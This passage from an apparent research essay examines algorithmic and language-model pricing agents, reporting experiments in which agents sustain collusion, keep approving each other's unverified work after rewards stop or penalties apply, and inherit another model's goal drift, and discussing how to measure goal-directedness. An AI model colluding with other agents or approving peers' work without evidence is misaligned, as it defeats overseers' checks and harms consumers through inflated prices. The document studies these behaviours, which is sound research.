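Other text the agents read can matter more than the notes. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started with language-model sellers that charged about the monopoly price in the standard market. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the market history roughly halved the price index. Combining both changes with less frequent decisions and prices drawn from a probability distribution lowered it to 0.13. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, but they show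 that changing what the agents read can remove most of the markup above Nash. Shortening the history without summarizing it didn't lower prices, perhaps because the agents could still see from a few recent periods that prices were high.

Cahyono's memory wipes support the same conclusion. Collusion vanished even though the model stayed the same, so something in the wiped text must have sustained it. But models differ in how they use that text. Deleting the past chat ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents but left the collusion rate between DeepSeek agents at 100%.

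An agent can even continue behavior that another model began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave several models a transcript in which a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, was supposed to maximize profit in a stock-trading simulation but had drifted toward low-emission companies. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash had kept to the profit goal when they started fresh but continued the drift when given the transcript. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

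A firm that gave its old pricing agent's records to a new model might therefore pass on the old behavior too. Cahyono's replacement tests didn't cover this, because each new agent started with an empty memory.

### Imitation, habit or a learned belief?

An agent that keeps approving might be imitating its earlier answers. It might be acting from habit, where reward has tied approval to this kind of situation and the response continues after the reward stops. Or it might be applying something it learned from its history. Cahyono favors this last explanation and describes the lesson as a belief that a summary is enough evidence.

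Language models tend to repeat themselves, so it is reasonable to suspect that an agent that keeps colluding may be imitating its own earlier replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models pay more attention to their own past replies as a conversation grows. Regularly clearing most of the history raised one small model's average score on eight tasks from 54 to 69. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models' final answers stayed close to their previous ones whether the earlier conversation was good or bad.

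To test whether the agents were only copying their past decisions, Cahyono ended the saved histories before the first episode in which both agents approved, so they contained mostly rejections. The agents then received a new rule that allowed them to approve based on a summary. Copying would have led them to keep rejecting, but 88 of the 90 first decisions were approvals.

This inertia control rules out blind copying, at least for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek, whose shortened histories contained only about two rejections on average. The control also provides little evidence about habit, because rejections had usually earned nothing and the new rule expressly permitted approval, which gave the agents good reason to change. The main experiment, by contrast, tests whether agents continue a rewarded response after the reward is removed.

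Other results also count against simple copying. Cahyono announced that complete records could now be sent, and also planted faulty work. Agents with a history of colluding approved that work in only 2 of 135 cases. In a smaller test, GPT-6-Luna agents approved in only 4 of 60 decisions when no messages could reach them. The agents evidently still took account of the evidence.

Remembering past rewards also seems to matter. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono stopped the reward and let agents remember only their last five episodes. They colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and in none of the 25 after that, when every rewarded episode had dropped out of memory. Agents with full memory colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in each period. Agents that remembered only two episodes stopped colluding at once, although those two included a recent joint approval.

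That is consistent with either a habit that depends on reminders of reward or a belief that depends on supporting evidence. The belief explanation doesn't easily account for the database pilot, because news that the reward has stopped gives an agent no reason to trust summaries less. It also doesn't easily explain why Gemini's approval rate fell from 100% to 56% alongside a newcomer that kept rejecting, unless the newcomer's objections changed Gemini's belief.

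The agents' own explanations are not conclusive evidence of why they behave this way. One Gemini agent recalled that strict adherence to the rule had led to failure and that flexibility had earned rewards, then wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn" and approved anyway. It may have been acting on a belief or making an excuse for a habit. Keppo and colleagues doubt that pricing experiments can identify the process behind collusion at all, and point out that regulators judge human sellers by their conduct for the same reason.

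A more direct test would be to show experienced agents a few convincing summaries that turn out to be false. Agents that approve because they trust summaries should quickly become more careful, even with the reward gone and the rest of their history intact, while agents that approve out of habit would probably change more slowly.

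## Does survival or collapse show that an agent has a goal?

Neither survival nor collapse shows on its own that an agent has a goal. An agent that pursued profit would stop charging high prices once a new rival didn't match them, while an agent that had only learned to charge 1.78 would keep charging it against any rival. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare what an agent earns after a change with the most it could have earned, and that comparison exists for pricing agents in only a few settings.

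### Three things that "goal" can mean

In research on pricing agents, "goal" can mean three things. The first is the profit signal used to update a Q-learning agent's table during training. The second is a stated goal, which is text in a prompt, such as Fish and colleagues' instruction to put the user's long-run profit first. The third is a goal-like disposition of the finished policy, which an agent has if it keeps securing some outcome by changing its means when circumstances change. For example, a mouse has such a disposition if it finds another route to the cheese after someone blocks the usual one, but has learned only a route if it keeps walking into the barrier.

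An agent can have one of these without the others. A frozen Q-learner has no prompt and no longer receives the profit signal, so any goal it has must show in how it prices. The GPT-4 sellers had a stated goal but no training in the market. Training on one signal can also produce a policy that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

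### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behavior, a view known as the intentional stance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a formula. For a chosen outcome, they construct model agents that pursue it with every possible degree of competence and otherwise act as randomly as they can. The score is how much better the best-fitting model predicts the real system's choices than random guessing does:

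$$\max_{\hat\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the real system's policy, $\hat\pi$ is one of the model agents, $a$ is the action taken in situation $s$, and $n$ is the number of available actions. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model does the same, and gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and an agent choosing among fifteen prices could score up to 2.71 per decision.

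The result depends on which outcome the researcher chooses. Any policy that never randomizes can get the maximum score if the outcome is its own action, so an agent that always charges 1.78 would look perfectly directed at charging 1.78. That is true but uninformative, so a useful test needs an outcome such as profit, which also depends on customers and rivals. The score also covers only the situations the system normally encounters, and rematching changes those situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes could separate true goals, which still predict behavior, from spurious ones that fit only the usual conditions.

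A low score may also mean that the agent lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's result with the best result its abilities allow:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R$ is the expected return, or total reward, so a score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities and 0 means random performance. In their tests, language models built towers from a few blocks, sometimes after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, did not fully use their abilities, often because they stopped measuring too soon. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) offers another definition, designed to be simpler to compute, and tests it in small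 simulated environments.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective. Drawing on Dennett's view that several descriptions of the same behavior can be equally good, they argue that a score shows how well a model fits a system, not what goal the system really has. They also object that MacDermott and colleagues' method assumes a single agent in an otherwise random environment. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

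Freezing the rival avoids the problem of having two agents, because a rival that never changes its table is part of the environment. But it doesn't show which description is right. A pair of agents that keeps returning to 1.78 could be pursuing profit, high prices or equal prices, and all three aims may lead to the same behavior as long as nothing changes.

### The wrong aim or lost competence

Langosco and colleagues studied what agents do when two aims that coincided in training later require different behavior. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skill after the change but uses it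 for the wrong aim. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead have lost the skill.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the problem much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could also handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

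In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) considered training with rewards from 0 to 1 that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. They proved that if the share $\alpha$ of training situations that separate the intended aim from a substitute is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can end with a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere. They propose training on the situations where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is largest. In grid-world tests, methods based on this idea misgeneralized less often than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

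Pricing agents face similar conditions late in training. Earning profit and bringing both prices back to 1.78 require much the same behavior, and the agents rarely meet situations where the two goals require different behavior. If an agent had learned to pursue the price itself, it would try to bring a new rival back to 1.78, even at a loss. Rematched Q-learners don't do this, including those that had settled on the same price before the rematch, so their failure looks like a loss of competence.

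Agents that charge a high price whatever their rival does are harder to classify. They keep charging it after the change, but repeating a price takes no skill. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires that a goal predict the behavior better than a fixed program does, and a program that always returns 1.78 predicts this behavior perfectly. The published pricing experiments therefore don't seem to contain a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

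Agents built on neural networks might learn preferences that carry over to new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 neural-network agents to reach objects of a particular shape and color in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. They fitted a single score to each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs not used for fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. So training on one or two narrow aims can produce fairly consistent preferences elsewhere. A Q-table has no comparable way to generalize, because the agent learns the value in each cell separately.

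### Four possible results

A profit-seeker should sometimes let high prices collapse. An agent that keeps its price high against a rival that always charges the Nash price earns less than it would by competing. Whether high prices survive is therefore a separate question from whether the agent responds profitably, and the two questions together give four possible results.

| High prices | Profitable response? | Closest findings | What researchers measured | What remains an inference |
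|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | Yes | Some of Tran and Yu's language models, trained against a rival that cheated | High profits with a copy, and full matching of price cuts | That matching was close to the best reply |
| Survive | No | Q-learners that see only their own price | High profits with new rivals in some markets | How much they would lose to a rival that undercut them |
| Survive | No | Tran and Yu's models trained against a copying rival | High profits with a copy, and no reaction to a price cut | That reacting would have paid |
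| Collapse | Yes | Keppo and colleagues' language model facing a frozen Q-learner | Prices about 2% above Nash | That cutting its price was a good reply, based on one run |
| Collapse | No | Standard Q-learners facing strangers | Low prices, and most agents undercutting a permanent punisher that had started out cooperative | How far they fell short of the best reply to the strangers |

The case that responding is profitable is strongest for the agents that match price cuts. In the standard test market, if a rival cuts its price by 10% from the monopoly level, a seller that keeps its price unchanged earns 0.237 and one that matches the cut earns 0.313. But Tran and Yu did not calculate the best possible reply, and these agents faced only copies of themselves.

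No experiment clearly shows prices collapsing because an agent responded well to an uncooperative rival, though a competent profit-seeker would respond that way. Standard Q-learners charge close to the best price against a rival that always charges the Nash price. But they charge about the same against a rival that charges the monopoly price, so their success against the Nash rival looks like a coincidence rather than a response to its price.

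The missing figure for standard Q-learners would be easy to obtain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated how much each agent could gain with the best possible policy against its own training partner. They have published the trained tables, so anyone could repeat the calculation for rivals the agent did not train with, without training any new agents.

### Is the agent the policy or the learner?

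A frozen policy is only part of a Q-learning agent, because freezing it stops the learning. When rematched agents keep learning, their profits mostly recover, and where costs differ they seem to settle on new prices. They reach the old outcome by new means, which is what goal-like behavior requires. A frozen policy can't find new means, so it may be an unfair test of whether the whole agent has a goal.

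Luo and colleagues take this broader view by scoring a policy together with its updating rule. They illustrate it with a small game between a matcher and a copier. With frozen policies, these two usually failed to keep prices high together in the earlier two-price example. When players in the small game can choose how fast to update, there is an equilibrium in which the matcher adapts, the copier stays fixed and the two cooperate.

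The argument for judging the frozen policy is that the learning rule optimizes for profit only because its designer built in the profit signal. Crediting the agent with a goal for that reason confuses the signal with the disposition that training produced. Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction in their example of evolution, where animals don't aim at the criterion by which natural selection produced them.

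The signal matters little once learning stops. The table still holds estimates of long-run profit, but the frozen agent uses them only to find the highest entry in each row. It would behave identically if the table were replaced with a plain list of 225 prices. The estimates could otherwise affect future prices only if learning resumed.

Rising profit also doesn't prove that the learner is good at pursuing it. Banchio and Mantegazza's simple learners earn more because their errors rise and fall together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that trained pairs may be in a self-confirming equilibrium, where each agent's estimates are correct for the situations it encounters and untested everywhere else. A better profit-seeker would find the opportunities its partner's table leaves open. Nobody has measured how much profit the relearned policies leave unclaimed after a rematch.

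Whether to judge the policy alone or the policy together with its learning rule depends on what a firm runs in the market and for how long. If the firm uses a frozen policy, the learning process that produced it can't correct a bad price. If the software keeps learning for tens of thousands of rounds, there is a stronger case that the policy and learning rule together have a goal, though a system that takes 40,000 rounds to respond to a new rival pursues it very slowly.

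Further learning doesn't necessarily replace what an agent learned earlier. Brown and Young trained most of their agents to reach one object and then another, and features of the first object still attracted them after the second stage. A neural-network pricing agent could likewise keep an old goal in a new market.

### What do language-model agents pursue after a penalty?

To judge whether a language-model agent has a goal, we should treat the model and the record it reads as one system. The best evidence on such agents' aims after collusion has formed is Cahyono's experiment, in which agents mostly kept approving each other's unverified work after a 10-point penalty.

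That may be consistent with pursuing reward, even though it looks like a failure to do so. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict on its partner's work is correct and another 10 when its partner's verdict on its own work is correct. If both have done good work and both approve, each earns 20 points, or 10 after the penalty. If both reject, each earns nothing. Two reward-seekers would therefore keep approving if each expected its own approval to lead the other to keep approving too.

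An agent that treated its partner's verdict as fixed would instead have no net gain from approving good work, because it would earn 10 points and lose 10. A 30-point penalty would remove the ambiguity, because each agent would then lose 10 points an episode from mutual approval.

Among GPT-6-Luna agents, the same 10-point penalty reduced joint approval far more when a message named the violation. This suggests the agents were responding to more than the points, though a reward-seeking agent would also react more strongly to a penalty it understood.

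Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making the outcome less valuable, because a habit tends to continue anyway. Stopping the reward is close to this test, and many agents kept approving. But approving carried no penalty once the reward was gone, so even an agent whose only goal was reward had no reason to stop.

If the agents were following a convention, each would approve because the other did. This partly fits Gemini, since its agents approved much less often beside a newcomer that kept rejecting. It doesn't fit DeepSeek, whose agents approved almost every time even then, and it fits GPT-6-Luna only weakly.

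The GPT-6-Luna agents did not behave like loyal allies either. In one of Cahyono's smaller tests, an auditor asked them whether their partner had sent its complete record, and the partner lost 10 points if they honestly said "no". The agents did not cover for the partner in any of their 60 answers. In another test, a partner admitted that two of its tests had failed and asked for approval as a favor. The experienced agents approved the incorrect work in only 2 of 27 cases.

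Cahyono's inertia control also makes blind copying unlikely. But Luo and colleagues found that language-model agents with more collusion in their history tended to sustain or restore it, even after a rival had exploited them. We would expect this whether the agents were imitating their history or applying a lesson from it.

GPT-6-Luna's agents are best described as having learned a narrow rule that a summary is good enough evidence. They applied that rule after the reward stopped and without a cooperative partner, but they did not extend it to lying or to knowingly approving bad work. It is unknown whether the model's pricing agents learn anything comparable, because replacement sellers in Cahyono's pricing pilot opened with high prices anyway.

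### A test that would separate the possibilities

A better test would freeze each agent and give it several new rivals that call for very different replies. For each rival, a researcher would calculate the highest long-run profit any policy could earn and the profit from pricing at random, then use Everitt and colleagues' ratio to measure where the agent's profit falls between the two. With two frozen tables there are only 225 situations, so the calculation is exact and takes little computing.

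The table shows how two fixed habits would score in the standard test market, calculated from the demand formula with fifteen prices and a discount factor of 0.95.

| New rival | Agent always charges 1.54 | Agent always charges 1.78 | Perfect profit-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges the Nash price | 0.90 | −0.32 | 1 |
| Always charges the monopoly price | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Charges 1.78 until undercut, then the Nash price forever | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1 |

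Each habit does well against one rival and badly against another, so someone who tested against only one rival could mistake either habit for a goal. No fixed price does well against all three rivals, because the punishing rival rewards a price of 1.78, which does worse than random against the Nash-price rival.

The scores of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's trained agents suggest a habit of charging 1.54 more than the pursuit of profit. At their reported average prices, the agents would score about 0.94 against the Nash-price rival and 0.68 against the monopoly-price rival, though the true scores are probably somewhat lower because the agents' prices varied around those averages. The 77% of agents that soon undercut the punishing rival could score no more than about 0.4 against it.

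These figures also show that an agent can ignore its rival and lose little profit, because profit changes slowly near its peak. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated grid, where even a perfect policy gave weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for a target as the target became easier to reach. A good test should therefore include rivals against which a wrong reply loses a lot of profit, and report the worst score as well as the average.

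The same method can cover changes in cost, demand and the number of sellers, provided the benchmark has the same information as the agent. An agent that sets prices using only a table of past prices has no information about cost, so it should be compared with the best single table for all the costs in the test, not with a policy designed for the new cost. If the agent can observe changes in its own sales, for example, the benchmark should use that information too.

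Researchers should also change things that ought not to matter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) rotated and reflected the grids that a language model had to cross and found no significant effect on its performance. The equivalent in pricing would be to multiply every price and cost by the same number. A seller that did worse after this change would be relying on familiar figures, such as a round price of $2.00.

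The model was less consistent in another of Arghal and colleagues' tests. It picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key, so an agent can reach its goal reliably and still tend to move toward something irrelevant. To detect this in pricing, researchers could calculate the same ratio for other outcomes, such as high prices or prices equal to the rival's. An agent that changed its tactics to secure high prices against many rivals, but lost profit by doing so, would be a real case of goal misgeneralization. Low scores on every outcome would suggest that the agent had lost competence or had an aim researchers hadn't measured.

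Testing language-model agents requires some adjustments, because their behavior depends on a growing record and computing an exact best reply is practical only against simple scripted rivals. But researchers can also change these agents' stated goal. For example, after a seller has charged high prices for a while, researchers could tell it to sell as many units as possible without making a loss. The seller should then cut its price almost to cost if it follows the stated goal, but keep the price high if it repeats its past behavior.
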